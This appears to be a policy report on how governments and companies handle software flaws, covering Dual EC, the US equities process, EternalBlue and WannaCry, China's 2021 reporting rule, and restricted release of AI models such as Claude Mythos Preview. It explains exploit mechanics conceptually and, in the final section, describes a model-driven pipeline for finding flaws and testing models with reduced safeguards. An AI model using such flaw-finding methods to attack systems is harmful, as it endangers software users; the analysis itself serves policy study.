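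Intelligence agencies call a weakness NOBUS, for "nobody but us", when they believe only they can exploit it. In one sense Dual EC met that standard, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has calculated the secret number from the official points. The intruder at Juniper didn't have to calculate it, because replacing a constant in ScreenOS was enough. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding a back door to a product without one usually takes extensive changes, which reviewers may notice.

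### Which testers found flaws

The testers had very different kinds of access:

| Tester | Access | Time | Right to publish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack panel, 1993 | Secret design, NSA staff and computers | Five weeks | Conclusions only | No flaw in the cipher |
| Blaze, 1994 | A working card, no secret design | Under a year | Yes | Fake LEAFs that defeat wiretaps |
| Biham and colleagues, 1998–99 | Published design | First notes in a day, main attack by 1999 | Yes | Attack on 31 of 32 rounds |
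| Ferguson, 2005 | Draft standard | Not known | Reported to the committee | Dual EC back door |
| Shumow and Ferguson, 2007 | Published standard | Not known | Yes | The same back door |
| Laboratory that certified ScreenOS | Product submitted for certification | Not known | Not known | Missed that the second generator never ran |
| Checkoway and colleagues, from 2015 | Dozens of software versions and a device | Months | Yes | How the Juniper back door worked |

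The NSA invited both Blaze and the panel, so invitation alone doesn't explain the results. Blaze could choose his own question and run thousands of trials without supervision. The panel's members knew far more about Skipjack, but they had postponed reviewing the part of the system where Blaze found the flaw. Their approval of the cipher was sound, but a buyer would have been wrong to treat it as approval of Clipper as a whole.

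More time helped when the system was complicated. Biham's group had findings on Skipjack within hours because the whole cipher fits on a few pages. ScreenOS was much harder to analyze. Several experienced researchers knew its random number code probably had a bug, but they still overlooked the shared counter until another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out. A laboratory working through a certification checklist was even less likely to find it.

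The right to publish made the biggest difference to the outcome. Ferguson's private report in 2005 led to an appendix that NIST advised people not to use. His public talk two years later convinced most independent cryptographers, but NIST and RSA kept Dual EC until the 2013 leaks. Even a correct, published warning can fail if the standards body trusts the agency that wrote the standard and vendors have reasons to keep using it.

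Independent outsiders also missed the 2012 change. They could have compared successive versions of ScreenOS, but none is known to have done so before Juniper's staff found the altered code. This supports giving some testers ongoing access inside a company, as some AI developers now do, while leaving them free to publish what they find.

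## When agencies keep software flaws to themselves, 2008 to 2025

With Dual EC, the NSA put a weakness into a standard and then had to get companies to adopt that standard. Intelligence agencies can also exploit flaws that programmers made by accident, but then they have to choose between keeping a flaw secret and reporting it so it can be fixed.

In the United States, officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It grew out of a presidential directive on cybersecurity from January 2008, and the government wrote its first charter in 2010. "Equities" is the government's term for the interests each agency has at stake. The process stayed secret until 2014, when a news report about a flaw called Heartbleed prompted the government to reveal it.

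### Heartbleed and the first public account

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection still worked, a visitor's computer could send the server a short piece of text, state how long it was, and ask for it back. The server didn't verify the stated length. Someone who sent four letters but claimed to have sent 64,000 would get back those four letters followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the site's secret key.

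Researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in April 2014, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this, saying the agencies had learned of Heartbleed when the public did and would have disclosed it if they had known earlier. It then revealed that they had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, which it called "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities" unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need.

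That description was generous. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it did so internally without involving the National Security Council. His account appears in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day. So during those years, the agency that stood to gain most from keeping a flaw secret was the one deciding whether to disclose it. The NSA was already using its most notorious exploit by then.

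### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. One computer could send another a list of extra information about a file, along with the list's total length. If the end of the list was malformed, Windows dropped that part and updated the length. The length was a 32-bit number, but a programming mistake made Windows replace only its lower 16 bits.

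The exploit sent a list with a stated length of 65,536 bytes, of which 65,373 were valid. In binary, 65,536 is a 1 followed by sixteen 0s, and the correction left the 1 in place and replaced only the 0s. The length therefore grew to 130,909 (65,536 + 65,373) instead of shrinking to 65,373. Windows set aside enough memory for the valid part and then copied far more, overwriting neighbouring memory with data the attacker had chosen. The attacker could then run any program on the machine without its user clicking on anything.

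NSA staff marvelled at the power of a Windows exploit and worried about the damage it could do if it got loose, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017). Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the NSA instead used it for more than five years.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, starting with exploits for network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Four people with direct knowledge of the inquiry told Reuters (2016) that investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer and that Russian hackers had found them there. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, current and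 former officials called the disclosures catastrophic for the agency.

The NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw only after realising it could no longer keep the tool from becoming public. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. On May 12 a program named WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment to restore them. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

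NotPetya followed on June 27. The same two governments attributed it to Russian military hackers. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software, then spread to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently.

Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, put the potential cost of WannaCry at $4 billion. The White House estimated that NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage. Both figures are rough, and EternalBlue caused only part of NotPetya's damage. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to reach other computers on the same network, including fully patched ones.

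The patch came out 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Most of WannaCry's victims were running Windows 7, for which the patch was free. Slow patching was already a familiar problem. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, notes that nearly a million machines still had the Conficker worm six years after its discovery.

A defender of the NSA would therefore be partly right to say that its warning came in time and that users ignored the patch. But users who patch slowly are the ones who most need an early warning. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, many vulnerable computers would by 2017 have been replaced with ones that already had the repair.

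Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). The comparison arguably understates the problem, because a thief can fire a missile only once, while North Korea and Russia could both use copies of the same exploit.

### The 2017 charter

In November 2017 the White House published a revised charter for the equities process. The security firm Flashpoint (2017) presented it as part of the government's response to attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya. According to the charter, disclosing a flaw is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases", and agencies should put the public's security first unless they can show an overriding need to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

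Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board. They include the CIA, the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, and the Defense Department, which represents the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The National Security Council oversees the process, the NSA acts as its secretariat, and no one from outside the government takes part.

An agency that finds a zero-day flaw submits a description and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to explain how either choice would affect them. If they can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal. After a decision to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to report it. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year. It must also reconsider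 within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are already using the flaw.

The charter's criteria are sensible. On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work and whether other methods would suffice. It also considers how relations with companies and foreign governments might suffer if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw.

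The board can't always answer these questions well. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggled to estimate such risks. A company may know how many direct customers run a piece of code but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or bank machines.

The board also has middle options. It can tell only selected organisations about a flaw, limit how agencies use it, or inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain.

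Some flaws never reach the board for a decision, because agencies can exempt any they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or got from a foreign government under an agreement with that government. They still have to report each exempt flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are.

The exemption for purchases is hard to defend on security grounds. A seller needs a non-disclosure agreement mainly so that it can sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exempt flaws are the ones that someone else is most likely to have already. The limited evidence also suggests that purchased flaws don't stay secret for long. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied included nine that the developers had bought from outsiders, and seven of those had become public after an average of less than a year and a half.

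### The first published count

Agencies had long claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed, but they gave no totals. A law passed in 2019 required ODNI to publish annual figures going back to 2018. The only figures made public so far are in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2025. In fiscal 2023, agencies disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had decided in earlier years to keep the other 10 secret.

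The single-page document doesn't say how many flaws the board reviewed, how many it kept secret, or how many flaws agencies exempted from review. It also doesn't explain why the board changed its mind about the ten. If the board did so because someone else had started exploiting them, that would have been valuable evidence about rediscovery.

If the board still disclosed about 90% of flaws in 2023, its 29 new disclosures would mean it kept only about three new flaws that year. The ten flaws it released from earlier years would then equal about three years of kept flaws. That is possible, but the board may equally have kept many more flaws than the old percentage suggests. Even a high disclosure rate wouldn't be very reassuring if the few flaws that agencies kept were as dangerous as EternalBlue.

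The law also required a count of how many disclosed flaws had since been patched. ODNI answered that the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. The purpose of disclosure is to get flaws repaired, so without this number the government can't tell whether its process works.

Congress receives a longer, classified report, but an aide to Wyden said the public still did not know how often agencies focused on attack outvoted those focused on defence. Only the reporting requirement is law, so a president can rewrite the rest of the process as long as the intelligence committees are told. Jason Healey, a cybersecurity scholar at Columbia University, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default changing from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret.

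### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two research teams tried to measure the rediscovery rate in 2017 and got quite different answers.

RAND obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group of developers that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and the flaws behind more than half of them were still unknown to the public. To estimate how long such flaws stay secret, they looked at the 127 exploits for which they knew the discovery date and whether the flaw had become public. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter stayed secret for no more than a year and a half, and another quarter for over nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted which would last.

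The researchers also imagined an agency that checks its stockpile once a year and throws out any flaws that have become public. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. If the agency checked every 90 days, the figure was under 1%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked instead for duplicates in records of flaws reported to software makers. The first version, published in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15% to 20% were discovered at least twice within a year. This figure turned out to be too high, because many of the apparent duplicates in the records for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

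In October the researchers published a corrected version covering 2,679 serious flaws, 12.7% of which had more than one discoverer. They also dropped an estimate that flaws the NSA had kept secret, and others had rediscovered, might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. No public research shows how the flaws the government holds differ from others, so the researchers had no sound basis for applying their rates to the NSA's stockpile.

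| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 207 exploits from one private group | 2,679 serious flaws in Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else makes the flaw public | A second party reports it before the patch |
| Found within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Found within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

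Much of the gap probably arises because different people were searching in different places. People who report flaws to Google and Mozilla often search the same popular programs with the same automated tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. Developers who sell exploits to governments have reason to search elsewhere. Some of those RAND consulted took pride in never using automated tools, and one recommended searching the parts of a program that are "the most annoying" to read.

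RAND's exploits are therefore closer to what an intelligence agency would hold. But they came from a single source, and unlike the Harvard data, RAND's data aren't public, so other researchers can't check the result.

The Harvard method can undercount independent discoveries because it misses anyone who finds a flaw and doesn't report it, and because it depends on good records. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, for example, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The method can also overcount independent discoveries, because one researcher's success can draw others to the same piece of code.

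Neither study measures how often a hostile intelligence service finds a flaw and keeps it secret, which is the main worry of people who favour disclosure. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's measure and suggests it may overestimate the risk. RAND's measure could also be too low, since a spy who finds a flaw has no reason to announce it. A state may not need to search for flaws if it can order companies to report them to it, as China has done since 2021.

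### The retention decision as a formula

An agency should keep a flaw only if the intelligence it expects to gain is worth more than the expected harm. Suppose *r* is the chance each year that someone else finds the flaw, *t* is the chance each year that someone steals it, and *n* is the number of years the agency plans to keep it. With *V* for the value of the intelligence and *H* for the harm if an adversary gets the flaw, the agency should keep it if:

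*V* > [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ × (1 − *t*)ⁿ] × *H*

The part in square brackets is the chance that the flaw gets out at least once. If someone else has a 5.7% chance of finding the flaw each year, the flaw has a 94.3% chance of staying secret for one year and about a 75% chance of staying secret for five (0.943⁵). The chance that someone else finds it within five years is therefore about 25%.

| Annual chance of rediscovery | Within five years | Within five years, adding a 2% annual chance of theft |
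|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 25% | 33% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, corrected) | 49% | 54% |
| 15% (low end of their first version) | 56% | 60% |

The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody outside the agencies can estimate the chance of theft. If the harm would be $4 billion, the estimated cost of WannaCry, the expected loss from rediscovery alone is about $1 billion at the lowest rate and $2.2 billion at the highest. The intelligence would have to be worth at least that much to justify keeping the flaw secret. Most flaws could never do that much damage, but the agency may not know in advance which ones could.

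Compounding either study's annual rate is problematic. RAND's own survival data show that half of the exploits became public within about five years, whereas compounding its 5.7% rate gives about a quarter. An average life of 6.9 years, with the constant risk that the researchers assumed, implies an annual rate of about 13.5%, close to the Harvard figure. The 5.7% is lower partly because it is a share of the whole stockpile, including exploits whose status the researchers couldn't determine and ones that routine software changes had disabled.

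The Harvard rates are unsuitable for a different reason. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, and the counting stopped once a patch came out. The first-year rate therefore can't be used to predict rediscoveries in the fifth year.

The best estimate for the kind of flaws agencies keep is probably about half in five years, because it comes from tracking such flaws over many years. The estimate also makes the two studies look much less contradictory. All of these figures predate AI models that can find flaws cheaply.

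The formula overstates the case against secrecy in some respects. When a well-meaning researcher rediscovers a flaw and reports it, the agency loses its tool but the public gets a patch. Disclosure also can't prevent all the harm, because some users won't install the patch. *H* should therefore include only the harm that earlier disclosure would have prevented. *V* should include only the intelligence that the agency couldn't have gathered some other way.

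Theft makes the formula too lenient, though. Rediscovery usually exposes one flaw at a time, while a thief can take a whole collection, along with working exploits. Because of the Shadow Brokers' leak, WannaCry's makers didn't have to find the flaw or write their own exploit code. An agency that weighs each flaw separately will underestimate this danger, because every flaw it adds to the stockpile makes a single theft more damaging.

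### The argument for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the 2017 charter came out, argued that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017)). Such actors might be foreign spies or terrorists who install every patch and don't fall for fraudulent emails, so a zero-day may be the only way into their computers.

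Disclosure may also bring less security than it seems to. If a program has hundreds of serious flaws, repairing one hardly slows an attacker, who can look for another. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* examined whether years of finding and patching flaws had measurably improved software. The data couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate, as they would if the supply were barely shrinking. Ablon and Bogart note that the low overlap in their data could mean that flaws are plentiful, so repairing one achieves little, or that they are very hard to find, so keeping one secret is fairly safe. Either explanation gives an agency some reason to keep a flaw secret.

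This argument works better for an obscure flaw than for one like EternalBlue, because the number of remaining flaws matters less when one of them is much more dangerous than the rest. Attackers could probably have found other ways into Windows in 2017, but few of those would have let a program spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers.

Using accidental flaws is also better than deliberately weakening products, as the NSA did with Clipper and Dual EC. An agency that exploits an existing mistake leaves users no worse off than before, as long as the exploit doesn't leak. If governments couldn't use such mistakes, they would probably push harder for built-in access.

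RAND's findings suggest a reasonable compromise. Because most exploits last for years, an agency needs only a few backups for each program, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that it could report similar flaws it doesn't need. It could also keep flaws for less time. One team of exploit developers said its customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months. By RAND's survival data, keeping a flaw for one year instead of five would cut the chance that it becomes public from about half to roughly one in seven.

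The annual review gives the board a chance to set such limits, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. In fiscal 2023, agencies disclosed ten older flaws that they had kept secret since at least the year before, and ODNI didn't say exactly how long they had held them.

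## China's rule that software flaws go to the state first, 2021 to 2025

The US equities process covers software flaws that government agencies find or acquire. Since September 2021, China has also collected flaws that companies find, which they must report to a ministry within two days, usually before a patch exists.

The government had been moving toward this rule for several years. In 2017 teams from the Chinese firms Qihoo 360 and Tencent won nearly 80% of the prize money at Pwn2Own, a Canadian contest in which researchers break into fully updated software. By 2018, according to *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024), the government had stopped researchers from competing abroad, and a domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, had opened in Chengdu. Qihoo 360's chief executive had called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China", according to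 *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. But the government still received only the flaws that people chose to give it.

### What companies and researchers must do

The industry ministry, the police ministry and the internet regulator issued the rule in July 2021. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), another Atlantic Council study, reproduces a machine translation of the whole text. The main duty applies to "network product providers", which supply hardware or software in China. A provider that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The report must identify the product and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. It doesn't have to include a working exploit.

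Providers must also repair flaws promptly and warn their users. If a flaw is in another supplier's component, they must tell that supplier immediately.

The rule encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry but doesn't oblige them to. It does limit what else they can do:

- They can't publish a flaw before the maker offers a fix, unless they consult the maker and the industry and police ministries handle the publication.
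- They can't distribute tools designed for attacking systems through the flaw, or exaggerate how dangerous it is.
- They can't publish flaws during major national events without the police ministry's consent.
- They can't give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but not a foreign government or a foreign security firm that might protect users in the meantime. If the maker does business in China, telling it also starts its two-day deadline for reporting the flaw to the state. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the state now collects nearly every flaw that people in China discover.

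That is probably too strong, because the text doesn't specify how the duty applies to multinational companies with Chinese offices, or how serious a flaw must be before a company has to report it. Scott and colleagues suspect that the vagueness is deliberate, since it lets officials enforce the rule when it suits them. At least a few foreign firms do comply. The duty remains in force, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

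### How the reports reach intelligence agencies

The ministry doesn't publish the reports. The rule requires it to pass them to a police ministry centre and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs an older flaw database and shares its contents with partner organisations, which are supposed to use that information to protect their customers.

Cary and Del Rosso identified those partners. One was the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Another was Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the US health insurer Anthem. A third was a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies network attack and defence. This is good evidence that organisations involved in hacking can see the reports. It doesn't show that they have used any particular report in an attack, although it would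 be surprising if they had never tried.

The Ministry of State Security has its own database, which companies join voluntarily. To qualify for the top tier, a company must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all 151 member companies and got 1,955 flaws a year, though nobody outside knows how many the companies actually submit.

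The police ministry may also have obtained flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in leaked chats, employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the ministry for zero-days from the contest. So when Chinese hackers use a new flaw, outsiders usually can't tell whether it came from reports required by the 2021 rule, the voluntary database, a contest or the hackers' own work.

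### China's case for the rule

The official purpose is defensive. Under its first article, the regulation aims to "prevent network security risks" by regulating how people discover, report, repair and publish flaws. A later article requires providers to ensure that flaws are patched promptly and that users get help protecting themselves. When the industry ministry published an earlier draft for comment, it said the aim was to carry out China's Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of flaws (DigiChina's *Translation* (2019)).

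Security firms that could see every report in a central database could program their products to detect attacks before a patch was ready, whereas American firms often learn of a flaw only when it becomes public or someone attacks a customer. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge this advantage but couldn't confirm that Chinese firms have that access. They did find that the ministry has a team that helps mobile app makers repair flaws, which probably benefits the weaker companies.

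Even so, the defensive case doesn't explain the whole rule. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, which leaves a government little time to protect anyone. The ban on telling foreign defenders may prevent some leaks, but it leaves foreign users of the same software without help. In 2019, industry associations had asked the ministry to follow the international standards for coordinated disclosure instead (DIGITALEUROPE, *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation*, 2019).

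### Alibaba's penalty over Log4j

The first known test of the rule came within three months, with a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs use to record events such as failed logins. Log4j treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch data from another computer. An attacker could type such text into a login form or chat window, and Log4j would fetch and run a program from the attacker's server.

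Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, found the flaw and emailed the volunteers who maintain Log4j at the Apache Software Foundation. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, established most of the timeline:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24 | Chen reports the flaw to Apache |
| November 26 | Two days have passed |
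| November 29 | Apache begins reviewing a fix, in public view |
| December 9 | A Chinese security firm posts about the flaw on WeChat, and Chen warns Apache |
| December 10 | Apache releases the patch |
| December 13 | Alibaba tells the industry ministry, according to the Chinese government |

If Alibaba had reported one of the most dangerous software flaws in years to the ministry within two days, the ministry would have known about it two weeks before the patch.

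On December 22, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, reported that the suspension was for six months. Benincasa writes that Alibaba was also fined, but other accounts mention only the suspension. The Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't find a public official explanation, and the Chinese government didn't answer its question about a penalty.

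The ministry may not have been enforcing the new rule. A source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract. Alibaba had told the component's supplier, as instructed. If Alibaba's own products contained Log4j, its probable offence was failing to tell the ministry as well.

Robert Silvers, who chaired the US board, said that "Alibaba did the right thing" (CyberScoop). The lesson for Chinese companies was presumably to keep reporting flaws to foreign maintainers but also to report them quickly to the ministry. Officials have enforced the rule unevenly. The online retailer Pinduoduo had about 100 staff looking for Android flaws it could use to spy on customers and competitors. The rule forbids this, but Benincasa reports that Pinduoduo faced no penalty.

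### Did Chinese researchers stop reporting?

Scott and colleagues counted how often Apple, Microsoft, VMware and other software suppliers credited Chinese organisations with finding flaws. They looked for changes when a draft law mentioning the duty to report flaws to the state appeared in July 2020, when the final rule came out a year later, and when it took effect. The counts for Apple and VMware did not change significantly at any of these dates.

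Microsoft's figures fell from 59 credits in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. A statistical model based on earlier months and on reports from elsewhere predicted about 27 a month, but the actual average was about 11.

The fall coincided with the draft law, but the draft probably didn't cause it. Almost all of it came from Qihoo 360, which had 691 credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. The United States had put the company under trade restrictions on June 5. Reports with no named company rose by a similar amount, so Microsoft may have stopped naming Qihoo 360. Yuki Chen, one of the company's best researchers, also left in 2020 to help found another firm, Cyber Kunlun, whose reports to Microsoft then rose steadily. Benincasa found that Chen alone accounted for over 60% of Cyber Kunlun's reports from 2021 to 2023, so Chen's departure may explain part of Qihoo 360's fall.

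Benincasa calculates that Chinese researchers made 27% of all flaw reports to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android from 2017 to 2023. That figure combines years before and after the rule, so reporting may have declined, but it can't have collapsed for most of the period.

The signs are worse for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in them each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. The database now had to wait for patches, which probably delayed some entries, but Cary and Del Rosso argue that the patches and entries would have appeared if the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws. One foreign manufacturer told them it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry but getting no reports back, while reports from Chinese researchers had dropped significantly. This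 is the best evidence that the rule reduced disclosure, but it consists of an inference from the database and one company's experience.

### Did Chinese hackers get more zero-days?

Microsoft (2022) said that increased zero-day use by Chinese state hackers over the previous year "likely reflects" the new rule. It listed five examples, and their dates provide a rough test:

| Product | Timing of the attacks | Could the rule have supplied the flaw? |
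|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Serv-U | By July 2021 | No, it wasn't yet in force |
| Zoho ADSelfService Plus | September 2021; flaw made public on September 6 | Only if someone reported it in the rule's first few days |
| Zoho ServiceDesk Plus | Late October 2021 | Possibly |
| Microsoft Exchange | October 21, 2021, days after the Tianfu Cup | Possibly, but the contest is the more obvious source |
| Atlassian Confluence | Probably four days before disclosure on June 2, 2022 | Possibly |

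Microsoft had no public evidence that anyone reported these flaws to the ministry before the attacks. Risky Biz News noted at the time that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory. Microsoft also said the rule sent flaws to the government before the product's owner learned of them, but the rule's two-day deadline starts only when the provider learns of the flaw.

The claim is still plausible, since the reports reach organisations that could use them. But Microsoft observed a correlation over one year, when Chinese hackers also had several other sources of flaws. The Log4j flaw doesn't help settle the question, because Alibaba reported it too late to give the state an advantage. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined classified information and found no confirmed attacks from China or elsewhere before the flaw became public.

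### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Through the voluntary Microsoft Active Protections Program, security companies in many countries also learn about important flaws before Microsoft releases the patches, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Each member is another possible source of leaks. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

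A more serious case came in July 2025, when attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. They combined one flaw that let them skip the login with another that let them run their own code. They also stole the servers' secret keys, which could let them back in even after the owner installed a patch. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of which it tied to the state.

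A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a contest in Berlin that May. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro told Reuters that Microsoft had notified programme members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft dated the first attempted attacks to July 7 as well. It released the first patches the next day, but they were incomplete. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details.

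The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them from someone else who knew about the Berlin demonstration. They couldn't have worked out the flaws from the patches, because the attacks began before the patches were released.

In August Microsoft said it would limit what it gave members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Instead of sample code that triggers a flaw, these members would get a general written description when the patch came out. The limit applied because of the law they were subject to, whether or not they had leaked anything. Chinese firms that had leaked nothing therefore lost their early warning too, as did the Chinese businesses they protected. Trusted partners with early access to AI models could leak unpatched flaws in the same way.

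### Researchers' choices and other governments' responses

The Chinese rule doesn't seem to have made researchers much less willing to report flaws to the big Western software companies. It still allowed such reports, and the rewards are substantial. Researchers in China earned about $4.2 million through one bug-bounty platform in 2021, a tenth of its total payouts, according to figures that Scott and colleagues reproduce. The Chinese state also has little reason to discourage these reports if the companies then have to send it a copy. Nobody can count how many flaws researchers reported only to the state, or chose not to look for.

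Other governments have not copied the full Chinese system. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act came closest, with a duty to report certain unpatched flaws within 24 hours. Benincasa describes an open letter in which senior figures from more than 50 organisations warned that dozens of agencies would gain access to a live database of unpatched flaws. The final law covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it gives governments far fewer secret flaws they could use for spying.

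Cary and Del Rosso advised against requiring companies to give American officials whatever they gave China, because the US government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks. They recommended publishing flaws faster instead. But by 2025, another Atlantic Council report suggested that the United States strengthen its own supply of exploits to stay competitive with China (Uren, 2025, in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*).

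## Limited release of AI models before the state took the lead, 2019 to May 2026

AI companies limited access to their models years before any government asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could turn a one-sentence prompt into a passable news story. The company held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

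Those nine months probably did little for security. People had some time to get used to machine-written text, but there was no specific flaw to fix. A delay is more useful when the model finds software flaws, because defenders can use it to patch them.

Government testing came next. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, test major new models before and after release. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested a new model from each company before release. CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

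NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that these companies may give testers versions with reduced safeguards or none. A tester with only the public version might learn more about how well a model refuses requests than about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The agreements covered testing and research, and didn't put agencies ahead of other customers or let officials choose who got a model next.

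### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly than OpenAI had with GPT-2, and said it had no plans to release the model generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used the model to search for software flaws. The company put a program and its source code on an isolated system and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and wrote a report if it found one. A final copy judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

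The crash flaw in OpenBSD was subtle. Computers number the bytes they send each other, and the recipient can acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the holes, here bytes 11 to 14, and deletes a hole once an acknowledgement covers it. When an acknowledgement reveals a new hole, OpenBSD attaches that hole to the last one on the list. If a single acknowledgement deletes the only hole and also adds a new one, OpenBSD has nothing to attach the new hole to, and the machine crashes.

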